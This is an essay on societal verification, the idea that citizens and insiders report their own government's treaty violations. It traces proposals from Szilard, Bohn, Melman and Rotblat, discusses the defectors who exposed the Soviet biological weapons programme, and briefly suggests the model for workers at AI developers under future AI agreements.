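# Societal verification: scientists and citizens reporting treaty violations, and its use as a model for AI staff

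## What societal verification is and why arms control looked for it

Societal verification relies on citizens, or members of a profession, to notice when their own government or employer is breaking an international agreement and report it to an outside authority. Scientists, lawyers and arms control analysts developed the idea between the 1940s and the 1960s, mainly for treaties on nuclear disarmament. Writers on AI governance now propose it for agreements that would limit the development of advanced AI. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, which the people who work there often know.

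The original reason for wanting such reports was that hidden warheads matter more when fewer others remain. If a treaty cuts two arsenals from ten thousand warheads each to a thousand, a party that hides fifty gains little over a rival that still has a thousand. If a treaty abolishes the weapon, a party that hides fifty, or even five, has the only ones in the world.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime Manhattan Project and later helped to found the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, wrote in *Societal Verification* (1993) that a verification system that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is generally acceptable for other kinds of weapon. For nuclear abolition, he argued, the error must be very nearly zero, because a state that kept or secretly built even a few bombs might use them for political blackmail. He thought that the techniques of his day could already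 protect a treaty that reduced arsenals to a few per cent of their size. He expected more research to improve them, but probably never enough to satisfy national security establishments about a treaty that eliminated nuclear weapons.

The figures of 90 and 95 per cent are Rotblat's judgement. He cited no measurement for them and did not explain what they are percentages of. They might be the chance of catching a given violation, or the share of hidden weapons that inspectors would find. If they are the share of weapons found, inspectors could still miss many. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) puts the American and Russian arsenals at about 7,000 weapons each, and a search that found 95 per cent of 7,000 would miss 350.

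South Africa's case suggests that his argument holds without the exact figures. South Africa decided in 1989 to give up its nuclear weapons, melted down the cores of six bombs and a planned seventh, and disclosed the programme in March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks civilian nuclear activity, then had wide access and the government's open cooperation. They found no sign that anything was missing, but still described their assessment as "not free from uncertainty". Even though the programme had built only six bombs, the agency did not conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. South Africa had made the job harder by dismantling the bombs before any inspector arrived, and Mian and colleagues expect better results where inspectors watch the dismantling.

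Nuclear material is harder to account for than finished weapons. Mian and colleagues put the world's stock of separated plutonium at about 510 tons. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2009*, by a group of arms control experts called the International Panel on Fissile Materials, quotes an estimate that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms. If 0.1% of the plutonium were unaccounted for, the missing material would be enough for more than sixty bombs.

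Rotblat made the importance of a few hidden bombs sound more settled than it is. The panel left the question open, saying that the answer depends on what a state could do with a brief monopoly, whether it is strong enough to resist a non-nuclear response, and what enforcement the treaty provides. The monopoly might be brief. Mian and colleagues quote a 1997 estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that, after abolition, the former nuclear powers and probably a dozen or more other countries could each build a dozen simple bombs within months in an emergency. That would leave a cheating state with less power to blackmail others. It also means that a state could cheat by hiding only the material and a team who know what to do with it, rather than finished warheads, and other people can notice such a team.

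### Checking by instruments and checking by people

Verification is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Specialists often divide this work into gathering facts and judging whether those facts amount to a breach. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls the first "monitoring" and reserves "verification" for the second, which is a political judgement. Under this division, a citizen's report is only evidence, and a government or an international body still has to decide what it proves.

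Technical verification relies on instruments, satellites, sampling, records and expert inspection. It works best at sites a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued undeclared nuclear work for years, mostly outside the scope of the IAEA's standard inspections (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, 2023). Inspectors also need access, which a state can withdraw or a war can end. In 2026 the IAEA said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" over Iran's enriched uranium, meaning its unbroken record of where the material was, while Tehran said war had made inspections impossible (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

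Societal verification relies on citizens or professional communities to notice and report treaty violations. Its supporters have mostly wanted to use it alongside monitoring instruments, because a tip can help inspectors decide where to point them. Inspectors could sample air and soil across a whole country and still miss a small, hidden plant of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* argues that their chances would be far better if someone had told them roughly where it was. The report also summarises an analysis by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who compares routine IAEA safeguards to a police patrol and reports from outside groups to a fire alarm. Routine safeguards continue whether or not anything is wrong. Outside reporting takes few resources until someone raises an alarm, but it depends on someone being in a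 position to notice the violation.

Interest in societal verification has depended on what other ways of detecting violations were available. According to Al-Sayed and colleagues, the idea was pushed aside during the Cold War because Americans worried about spying and because states were secretly developing surveillance aircraft and satellites. Rotblat revived it and gave it its present name in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and events in Iraq had just shown what inspectors could miss.

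NTI has since adopted a rival definition of "societal verification", in which states or international organisations use information that individuals and expert communities generate, such as social media posts or outside experts' readings of commercial satellite images. The definition expressly excludes "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". There is a good case for this narrower programme because it does not require anyone to risk prison, but it leaves out the central element of Rotblat's proposal, which was citizens deliberately reporting their own governments.

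Such reports come from members of the public and from insiders. Citizen reporting is reporting by any member of the public, whether or not they work in the restricted activity. They might notice a building site, guarded lorries, or pollution near a plant. Insiders, whose work gives them direct knowledge of the activity, can see whom a laboratory is hiring, what it is buying and what the research is for.

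There are many more members of the public than insiders, but most could not tell a weapons plant from any other factory. Insiders understand what they see, but they have often sworn secrecy and face heavier retaliation. As the panel points out, their information is also harder for an outsider to confirm, though potentially much more valuable. Rotblat expected nuclear cheating to be unusually vulnerable to detection by both groups, since a hidden arsenal needs complex facilities and many people with specialised skills. Mian and colleagues think that reports from people would help most with research and development. That seems right, because satellites cannot detect work such as computer modelling of an imploding bomb core.

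### Whistleblowers, defectors and spies

A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately discloses wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret Dimona nuclear site from 1976 to 1985, photographed the parts of the plant he could reach and gave the pictures and his notes to the *Sunday Times* of London, which published the story in October 1986. According to Mian and colleagues, he said at his trial that he had wanted to force Israel to acknowledge its weapons and open the programme to inspection, so that it could disarm. Israeli agents had kidnapped him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for breaking his secrecy oath. Israel had never joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, so he had not exposed a breach of an international agreement. His defenders and most Israelis disagree about whether he disclosed "wrongdoing"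 at all.

A defector leaves a country and gives information about it to another government. When Ken Alibek joined Biopreparat, the main Soviet agency for biological weapons research, in 1975, he learned that its work violated a treaty his country had signed. He also heard that the Americans had a secret programme. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* recounts that he went to work, and revealed the details only after he had left the country. A defector may want a new life as much as an end to the programme, and the foreign government has its own reasons for publishing or withholding the information. Asylum protects the defector from the home country's courts, but it doesn't protect relatives who stay behind.

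A recruited spy stays in the job and passes secrets to a foreign intelligence service for money, out of conviction or under pressure. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, volunteered to spy for the West and gave British and American officers documents on Soviet missiles in 1961 and 1962. The Soviets shot him for treason in 1963. A spy's information can be as accurate as a whistleblower's, but the intelligence service that receives it usually wants to keep it secret, and spying is a serious crime in almost every country.

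States have seldom given these distinctions much weight when the secrets were their own. Rotblat complained that when people put humanity above national law, governments denounce them as "dissidents, traitors or spies". He wanted a treaty to make reporting violations a legal right and duty instead of a crime.

### Four treaties

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and has 189 member states. It has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Its members were still negotiating over compliance and verification in August 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

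Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. They also accept IAEA safeguards, which are monitoring and inspections to check whether they keep the promise.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their chemical weapons, open them to inspectors and destroy them on a timetable. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague carries out the inspections. It can also send a team at short notice to any site in a member state when another member requests a challenge inspection.

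The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It has 75 parties and 26 further signatories (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026). This was the kind of treaty Rotblat had in mind. Mian and colleagues urged its negotiators to include a "Rotblat clause" that would require citizens to report violations and would protect those who did, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

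### What a reporting system needs

Mitchell named three conditions for a useful fire alarm at the IAEA: groups able to detect suspect activity, incentives that favour reporting it, and an agency with the resources and authority to tell true alarms from false ones and use the true ones. In more detail, these conditions form a chain of six links.

1. A witness has to see the violation and recognise it as one. A technician who knows a single room of a plant may manage the first and not the second.
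2. The witness has to be willing to speak, against loyalty to colleagues and country, fear of punishment, and the common belief that the other side is cheating too.
3. The report needs a legal footing. Some rule must forbid the activity, and some rule must permit or require a person to disclose it. Vanunu had neither.
4. There has to be a recipient outside the violator's control whom the witness can reach. In 2009 the IAEA had no formal channel for reports from individual scientists or private organisations, the *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* observed.
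5. The recipient has to test the report, since a false accusation against a state carries a political cost. The panel's model was the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor analyses each outside communication and opens an investigation only on a "reasonable basis".
6. Someone has to respond, with an inspection, a demand for an explanation or a penalty. As NTI puts it, if states can violate a treaty's provisions with impunity, "there will be no deterrent effect", however good the monitoring.

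The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances for each link. As an illustration, if each of the six links held four times out of five, independently of the others, only about one violation in four would end in action (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). More witnesses improve the odds at the first two links, where one observant and willing person may be enough. They help much less at the other four, because every witness depends on the same laws, office and governments.

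## The reporting schemes proposed from Szilard to Rotblat

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, was one of the first to suggest that citizens and scientists should help verify a disarmament treaty. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* traces the idea to his essay "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?", published in 1946 in *One World or None*, a book of warnings by atomic scientists. Time's notice of the book, *World War III Preview*, reported his belief that international inspection could stop countries from making atomic bombs. But in remarks to a conference at about that time, Szilard doubted that "purely mechanical gadgets like inspection" could deal with the situation. Fuller schemes followed between 1956 and 1961.

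### Bohn, Melman, and Clark and Sohn

Lewis Bohn developed the idea in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the Air Force, and in a 1961 book chapter on what he called non-physical inspection. A violation leaves traces in buildings and materials, and also in the memories of people who took part in it or noticed it. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes the method as looking for violations in people rather than places.

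Under Bohn's plan, anyone who knew of a violation would have to tell an international control agency. Every government in the treaty would pass laws making it a crime to break the treaty's rules or hide a breach from the agency. It would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would count as a major violation. Informants could receive money or other rewards. *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971), a law journal article that reviewed the early schemes, lists Bohn among those who also wanted telephone offices in the participating countries, so that people could report anonymously even if the police tapped the lines. *Whose Nuclear Test* (Bohn, 1963) later applied non-physical inspection to a ban on nuclear tests.

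Under the publicity rule, a government that meant to cheat would first have to tell its engineers that failing to report violations was a crime, and then ask some of them to keep silent. Portnoy thought that such publicity campaigns would damage morale and leave officials unsure of their government's real policy, which might deter cheating even if nobody reported anything. He had less faith in the legal duty to report, arguing that people who receive contradictory orders from their government will usually do nothing, especially if they think changed circumstances justify the violation.

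Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, independently reached much the same idea. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) called an inspection system workable if it made evasion extremely difficult, without promising that it would catch every violation. He tried to estimate how much work a serious evasion would take. He supposed that a country would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate one of the world's larger land areas. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to produce, and an hour of labour, with overheads, cost about $5, so each missile represented some 400,000 hours of work, or 200 people working for a year. The whole force would therefore take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, not counting research, factories or warheads.

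With so many people involved, Melman expected somebody to talk. In a short history of these proposals, Bansak (2012) quotes his claim that "only one leak of information" would be enough to frustrate the use of a secret stockpile. Reports would go to an international inspectorate by ordinary post. The inspectorate would send test letters from different parts of each country, and any that went missing or arrived opened would be evidence of cheating. It would also have guaranteed time on radio and television, and would advertise in technical journals, telling workers which signs to look for, such as particular machines or parts made to unusual dimensions.

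Melman's figures count the people who work on a missile, whether or not they know what they are working on. Portnoy cites an estimate that even the V-2, a relatively simple German rocket of the Second World War, had more than 80,000 parts, and asks how many of the people making them would have realised that they were helping to break a treaty. There might be few in the Soviet Union, where even senior officials saw only their own part of a project. Fewer people would also know about a violation of a more ambitious treaty, so Melman's argument is strongest for treaties that would survive some cheating. Portnoy thought that neither superpower could secretly build enough missiles to upset a balance of well over a thousand launchers each without many thousands of people knowing. If the treaty banned nuclear weapons altogether, a small group of scientists and politicians could break it by assembling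 three or four warheads that would fit in suitcases.

*World Peace Through World Law*, by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, first published in 1958, redrafted the Charter of the United Nations (UN) to provide for general disarmament under a UN Inspection Service. Anyone with information about a violation would have to report it to the Service immediately. The General Assembly would later decide how much to reward informants and on what terms to grant them and their families asylum. No nation could penalise a person or organisation, directly or indirectly, for supplying information. Bohn had relied on each country's criminal law, but Clark and Sohn placed the duty on individuals in the Charter itself, so a government could not avoid it by failing to pass a statute.

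### Szilard's million dollars

Szilard described the best-known reward in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961; online edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019), a fictional history in which scientists, supposedly advised by dolphins, help to bring about disarmament in the 1980s. At a conference in Vienna, American delegates object that foreign inspectors, however many, might never find bombs that Russia had hidden with the wholehearted help of its own engineers. A Russian scientist proposes a way to make that help unreliable. The head of the Soviet government would announce that any hidden bombs must be the work of overzealous subordinates, and that patriotic citizens should report them to an International Control Commission. The Russian government would pay an informant $1 million and let him take his family abroad to enjoy it.

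The Commission would keep offices in every Russian city, where an informant could go with his whole family to make a statement. If the Commission judged that the statement revealed a violation, the government would immediately deposit the million dollars with the Commission. The government could recover the money only by proving that the information was wrong. Informants who stayed in Russia would report to the Commission every six months, to show that nobody had arrested or shot them, and would collect an instalment of the award each time. Arresting or shooting an informant would also violate the treaty, and anyone who reported it would earn another million dollars.

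Portnoy found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver such rewards, or protect an informant's right to travel, against the will of a hostile government. Szilard's plan partly addresses this, because a government that refused to pay or blocked the border would reveal that it had something to hide. In the story, the great powers can leave the agreement at any time without giving a reason, so it lists no compulsory inspections. Each power has to find its own way to convince the others that it is not cheating, or they will leave and rearm. A government that wanted the treaty to last might therefore agree to pay people to expose its violations.

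Szilard also included two difficulties. First, while countries still had some legal rockets, which they moved about to protect them from attack, informants could reveal the locations of those rockets as easily as those of illegal ones. The conference proposed marking the legal rockets and letting governments "inspect" informants as they handed over their information, which would surely frighten off many of the people the offices were meant to attract. Second, some of the American delegates did not object to the plan as a way of detecting violations, but doubted that their own government would end the agreement even if it learned of a serious one. To make a response more likely, the conference proposed a set of agreed arms levels, so that a country could respond to a violation by partly rearming.

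Szilard (1961) made the proposal in earnest in *On Disarmament*, a paper for a Pugwash meeting. The American president would appeal to the public and pay the award, tax-free, from a contingency fund. Szilard had discussed citizen reporting with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev on 5 October 1960 and came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider it. He was unsure whether that government could make it work even if it wanted to, because Soviet citizens might not believe that any agency would dare to disobey orders and hide a bomb. The problem in the United States was that people would get tired of looking if there was nothing to find.

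To keep them looking, he suggested a game in which the government would appoint committees of three to seven people, and each committee would hide a bomb or rocket somewhere in the United States. The committees could lie, cheat and threaten to keep it hidden, and their members would earn a bonus equal to their salaries for every year they succeeded. For each hidden weapon, the government would give the Control Commission a sealed, numbered envelope describing the hiding place, mixed in with similar envelopes holding blank paper. Citizens who found a weapon would receive a substantial reward, and if no envelope matched the weapon, the government had been cheating.

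Other countries could use the envelopes to measure how alert Americans were. Suppose that 1,000 sealed envelopes remained, and ten of a random fifty contained descriptions. About 200 weapons would still be hidden, although with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from roughly 110 to 330. If citizens had found another 100 during the year, a hidden weapon would have had about one chance in three of discovery. Szilard argued that weapons hidden outside the game would be just as easy to find, since a government could hide them no better in secret than it did in the game. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the same government would choose the committees, and it could appoint clumsy ones for the game and save its best people and deepest tunnels for the weapons it really meant to hide.

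Most of these writers had little to say about telling true reports from false ones. Portnoy noted that several had seen the danger of false reports but none had tried to deal with it. He proposed a method modelled on the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953. The Commission rejected about 95 per cent of them without asking the accused governments to comment, and passed on only about eighteen cases for a final decision. Under Portnoy's scheme, a treaty authority would send each report to a rival power, which would compare it with its own satellite pictures and intelligence. If the rival was still worried, the authority would ask the accused government for an explanation and, if necessary, an inspection. Sanctions would come last. The scheme might well work, but it would pass a citizen's report straight to the government that his own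 country feared most, which would make it much harder to deny that he was a spy.

### Rotblat's scheme

Politicians and academics had almost completely ignored the idea for years by the time Portnoy wrote. When Joseph Rotblat revived it in 1992 and 1993, he borrowed freely from Bohn and from Clark and Sohn but narrowed the purpose from general disarmament to the abolition of nuclear weapons. The treaty would contain a clause making it every citizen's right and civic duty to report attempted violations, and each country that joined would write the same into its own law. Rotblat thought these laws might pass more easily than people feared, since they would only support a promise the government had already made. He suggested testing opinion by putting such a clause into every new treaty.

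An agency under the UN would receive the reports and run monitoring offices in the member countries. Advertisements on television and in newspapers would remind people of their duty and tell them how to contact the agency. Rotblat expected this education to take considerable effort, because reporting on one's own government goes against traditional loyalties. A 1958 opinion poll in six countries encouraged him to believe that enough people would report violations, and he hoped people would come to feel loyal to mankind as well as to their nation.

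He proposed that scientists and engineers look for violations systematically instead of waiting to come across them. They would form watchdog organisations and keep a register of specialists able to build a bomb. The watchdogs would note when these people changed jobs, began to publish differently or stopped publishing. They would also look for new university projects without a proper justification, institutes that recruited more young scientists than their stated work required, and large purchases of certain equipment and materials. Plants that enriched uranium or processed spent reactor fuel would be open to the watchdogs as well as to IAEA inspectors.

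When scientists stop publishing, it can be a clue to secret weapons work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, but he had noticed a whole field stop at once, and individual specialists change jobs and stop publishing for many ordinary reasons. As an illustration, if a register held 50,000 names and one person in ten moved each year, the watchdogs would have 5,000 moves to explain, and a secret team of forty would be less than one per cent of them. The register would be most useful for spotting clusters, such as a dozen metallurgists leaving different universities for the same obscure institute, or for checking an existing suspicion. A government that knew about the register could also keep its bomb designers in their old posts and go on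 publishing papers under their names.

Rotblat was less keen than Szilard or Bohn on rewarding informants. He would have covered their expenses, and he accepted that a larger reward might sometimes be useful. But he thought people should report out of moral obligation, and that rewards could encourage false reports. He also worried that a government planning to cheat might send the agency many hoaxes to discredit it. He therefore suggested that the agency disregard anonymous reports, check the good faith of everyone who came forward before acting, and perhaps punish deliberate lies.

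The ban on anonymous reports would reduce the number of hoaxes, but it would also exclude the frightened technician for whom Bohn wanted untraceable telephones. In a dictatorship, almost every honest witness would be frightened. A better rule would let the agency know the witness's name but keep it from everyone else, which Rotblat's wording does not rule out. Anonymous tips would still be worth using when they contain something inspectors can check for themselves, such as the location of a building.

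### What Rotblat took for granted

Rotblat acknowledged that his scheme depended on a political climate in which governments already regarded the elimination of nuclear weapons as realistic and desirable. That assumption is fair for negotiating a treaty but less helpful for keeping one. A country is most likely to cheat after that climate has changed, when its leaders feel threatened again and its citizens may agree with them.

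His scheme also depended on a UN strong enough to receive accusations against any state and act on them. In 1993 he could cite its new standing after the Cold War and the Secretary-General's proposals for keeping and enforcing peace. However, the five permanent members of the Security Council still have nuclear weapons, and each can veto enforcement against itself or an ally. Even if the agency collected excellent reports on one of them, they might not lead to enforcement.

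Rotblat believed that countries would have to give up the idea of absolute sovereignty, and he offered the European Community as a sign that they were doing so. Even the British House of Commons, he wrote, had conceded that Community law took precedence over its own. Britain left the European Union in 2020. Limits on sovereignty can last for decades, but Britain's exit shows that a parliament can take its powers back, and it could repeal a reporting law as it could any other statute.

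His scheme also depended on open science. He expected the treaty to close or convert weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California. That would end the official reason for secrecy, so scientists could know what their colleagues were doing and a hidden team would stand out more. But companies would still keep research secret from competitors, and the armed forces would still keep their work on other kinds of weapon secret. A covert bomb programme could use either as cover.

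Rotblat used the case of Iraq under Saddam Hussein to answer critics who had always said that citizen reporting would fail in a dictatorship. He argued that if Iraq refused to join the treaty once most of the world had signed it, other states would take this as a declaration that it wanted nuclear weapons, and would use sanctions and import controls to keep it from getting them. If Iraq joined, it would have to accept the whole system, including monitoring offices in the country where Iraqis could report violations. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. He added that even undemocratic countries have many scientists with a social conscience, but conceded that inspectors would need to be much more vigilant there.

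This answer is only partly convincing. A monitoring office in Baghdad would have given witnesses somewhere to go, but the secret police could have watched who went in, and a right to report gives little protection where the government ignores its own laws. Szilard's plan does more to address this danger, because his informant arrives with his whole family and the Commission then checks regularly that he is alive. Joining a treaty had not stopped Iraq before, since it belonged to the NPT while it pursued the undeclared nuclear work that Rotblat himself used to show the weakness of inspections. The threat against countries that stayed out depends on nearly every other country joining, and today all nine nuclear-armed states remain outside the treaty that bans their weapons and face no sanctions for it. Rotblat is more convincing when he says that a few reports would be enough. Even a brutal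 government has to frighten or persuade every person who knows, and one engineer who gets out of the country may be enough to expose the violation.

### The turn to outside observers

Interest returned around 2012, when Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, gave speeches suggesting that the public could help to verify treaties with their phones and social media accounts. Tablets contain motion sensors that detect which way is up and can also pick up tremors. If thousands of tablets in one region shook at the same moment, a central computer could locate the source, and experts could then decide whether it was an earthquake or a nuclear test. She also imagined a "verification challenge", in which a country would recruit its citizens to help prove, using their phones, that it had no missiles hidden in the woods.

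The challenge resembles Szilard's game, and something like that game had already been tried. In 2009 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, moored ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. More than 4,300 teams entered. A group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in under nine hours by offering money both to people who spotted a balloon and to people who recruited them. The result is good evidence that payments can mobilise a crowd quickly, but not that the crowd would find a warhead, because DARPA had put the balloons where people could see them and nobody was threatening the searchers. Gottemoeller acknowledged that caves and deep tunnels might defeat the method, and that governments might fake the results or punish people who took part.

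In its 2014 report, NTI proposed observers who were still more independent of the activity they watched. The report opens with an imagined scenario in which a new building appears in a country with nuclear treaty commitments. A blogger posts a satellite picture and asks what the building might be. Image analysts, engineers and people who speak the local language assemble a strong circumstantial case that something is wrong, while governments consult their own satellites, search social media and ask suppliers about unusual orders. NTI distinguished observing, which means gathering information people already produce for other reasons, from mobilising, which means asking them to produce more.

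Researchers outside government had been doing this kind of work for decades. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began publishing detailed handbooks on nuclear arsenals in 1984, starting with the American arsenal. Commercial satellite images became available in the 1990s. In the early 2000s, false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons gave analysts another reason to check what governments told them.

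*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, by the organisers of a 2023 workshop at Princeton University, argues that this monitoring has a "selective gaze", a phrase from earlier research on satellite activism. Most of the money, skills and pictures are in the United States and Western Europe, and analysts there tend to study countries that their own governments already distrust. A government or a tip draws attention to a site, analysts buy pictures of it, newspapers publish what they find, and officials call for an investigation, which raises new questions about the same country. Al-Sayed (2022), in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, goes further and says that states have co-opted such work to serve American and Western dominance.

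Neither work measures how unevenly analysts divide their attention, and the Natural Resources Defense Council's first handbook is a counterexample, because it dealt with the council's own country. The criticism is more convincing for the period after the Cold War, when by the organisers' account analysts turned increasingly from the arsenals of nuclear-armed states to suspected programmes elsewhere. Rotblat's citizens would report on their own governments, so in principle every country would have critics inside it. In practice his scheme would also be uneven, because people in free countries would report more than people in countries where they were afraid to. Free countries could then look like the worst offenders.

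Distrust of who is watching whom also affects whether people will take part. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification* (Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim), an exchange between writers from Egypt, India and Malaysia, Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan says that many people in developing countries see arms control as an instrument of Western domination. She thinks it may be irresponsible to encourage citizens of some countries to help with verification, given the personal risk. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim doubts that the legal duty to report that Rotblat proposed would overcome this cynicism on its own. He sees more hope in appealing to people's professional interests. After investigators looked into a Malaysian engineering firm over parts for Libya's uranium enrichment programme, Malaysia passed a strict export law in 2010, and engineers in such firms now have their own reasons to notice a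 suspicious order.

An engineer who knows what a part is for has information that no satellite can collect. In NTI's imagined case, the analysts can describe the building, its power supply and the lorries outside, and infer from these what probably goes on inside. An employee could tell them what the plant makes, how much it has made, who gave the orders and whether there is a second building that nobody has photographed. Phones are not much help either, since a secret plant can ban them, and a network of motion sensors would detect a nuclear test but not a warhead in storage. If a government declares 200 warheads and keeps ten more in an ordinary-looking depot, there may be no new construction or tremor for outsiders to detect, but the people who moved the ten warheads would know about them.

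## How defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme

Western governments had suspected for a decade that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but they did not learn the size of its biological weapons programme until a laboratory director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989. More defectors followed. Information from Pasechnik and the others led to inspections, a Russian admission and the dismantling of part of the programme, although the military laboratories at its centre stayed closed to outsiders.

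Britain's draft of the convention had included on-site checks and a ban on research, which might have exposed the programme sooner. American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme.

### Suspicions before 1989

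In 1979 anthrax killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, according to The Irish Times' obituary of Pasechnik, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. The district where people fell ill lay downwind of a military biological laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States protested six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to slides for a University of Maryland lecture on the programme. The Soviet Foreign Ministry answered that the Americans were harming the treaty and destroying détente. In 1988 three Soviet medical experts travelled to the United States to argue that the outbreak had been natural.

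For anyone who doubted the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the outbreak was good evidence that the laboratory handled anthrax. It was weaker evidence of a weapons programme, because the treaty allows research on dangerous germs for vaccines and other defences. It also didn't show how many other laboratories might be involved. Satellite pictures could show a large new plant, but the same fermenters can grow germs for a vaccine or a bomb.

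Some American accusations were also wrong. The Reagan administration alleged that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were using fungal poisons known as "yellow rain", but according to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet programme never produced any. The US government still thought its general case was strong enough to publish in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986).

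Christopher Davis joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for American television, he says that he and his colleagues firmly believed the Soviet Union had a substantial secret programme, while many academics thought they were exaggerating. He recalls that they had "quite a lot of the bones", but little detail and nothing conclusive about actual weapons.

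### Biopreparat and its cover stories

Much of the hidden work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation the Soviet government created in 1973 and presented as a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines. The armed forces paid for it and set its tasks, and they also ran their own laboratories. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993) put Biopreparat's staff in the 1980s at 25,000 and its budget at 100 million roubles a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* cites an estimate of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists, at 47 or more laboratories and test sites.

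Each institute had two layers of cover story, which officials called legends. Local people were told that it did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of its work was civilian. Anyone who learned that some of the work was secret was told that it was for defence against germ warfare. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, gives the example of work on a dangerous virus, which officials would have explained as vaccine development. The defensive story was especially useful because the Soviet Union did have a large, secret defensive programme.

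Only a few employees were cleared to know that the programme's purpose was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, the number was 30 out of 4,200, or about 0.7 per cent, according to the University of Maryland slides. If the same share held for all 25,000 Biopreparat employees, fewer than 200 people would have officially known. For more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect, no senior insider is known to have told a foreign government about the programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in it during that time, but most of them had not been trusted with the secret.

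Many others must have guessed that they were working on weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. But scientists could have known this without knowing that a treaty banned it. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention. Pravda, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported that it was in force without printing the articles that contain the ban. Lewis Bohn's rule that governments must publicise a treaty's prohibitions would have helped here.

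Scientists in the military institutes heard about the treaty but were assured that the Americans were breaking it. The FBI and the US Army had once encouraged this belief through a double agent, who went on telling Soviet intelligence that the American weapons programme continued in secret after President Nixon ended it in November 1969. White House and CIA officials found out in 1971 and had the deception stopped before the treaty was signed. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists and concluded that the deception had not influenced the decision to cheat.

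### Pasechnik's defection

Pasechnik was 38 when the Soviet authorities offered him an institute to run in Leningrad, with an unlimited equipment budget and the freedom to recruit 400 of the best scientists. He expected to do basic research, but his superiors told him to study how to make germs more effective as weapons. From 1983 to 1985 the institute worked on tularaemia, a disease people can catch from rabbits, and then it worked intensively on plague. Because it stood in the middle of a city, it tested its equipment with harmless vaccine strains, while another institute near Moscow grew the lethal ones.

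He told Urban that he had worked out the programme's aims from top-secret documents, but learned only after defecting that it violated a treaty. He left out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to help stop it. According to The Irish Times, he had repeatedly tried to move some of the research to civilian purposes before he left. He made those attempts within the Soviet system, and as far as anyone has reported, he told no outsider about the weapons until he was abroad.

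In October 1989, while visiting France, Vladimir Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. According to Zilinskas, British intelligence confirmed his identity within hours and flew him to England. Urban's earlier article says he defected on a business trip to Britain, but the Paris account is more specific.

Davis remembers his heart sinking when he read the first message about what Pasechnik had said. Specialists had argued about whether any Soviet programme was meant for the battlefield or was "strategic", meaning that it could decide the outcome of a whole war, for instance by spreading plague or smallpox through enemy cities. Pasechnik's information suggested that the programme was strategic. Over the following months he described a network that had operated across the Soviet Union since the early 1970s, and attempts to engineer plague bacteria that antibiotics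 could not kill, which he said were unfinished when he left.

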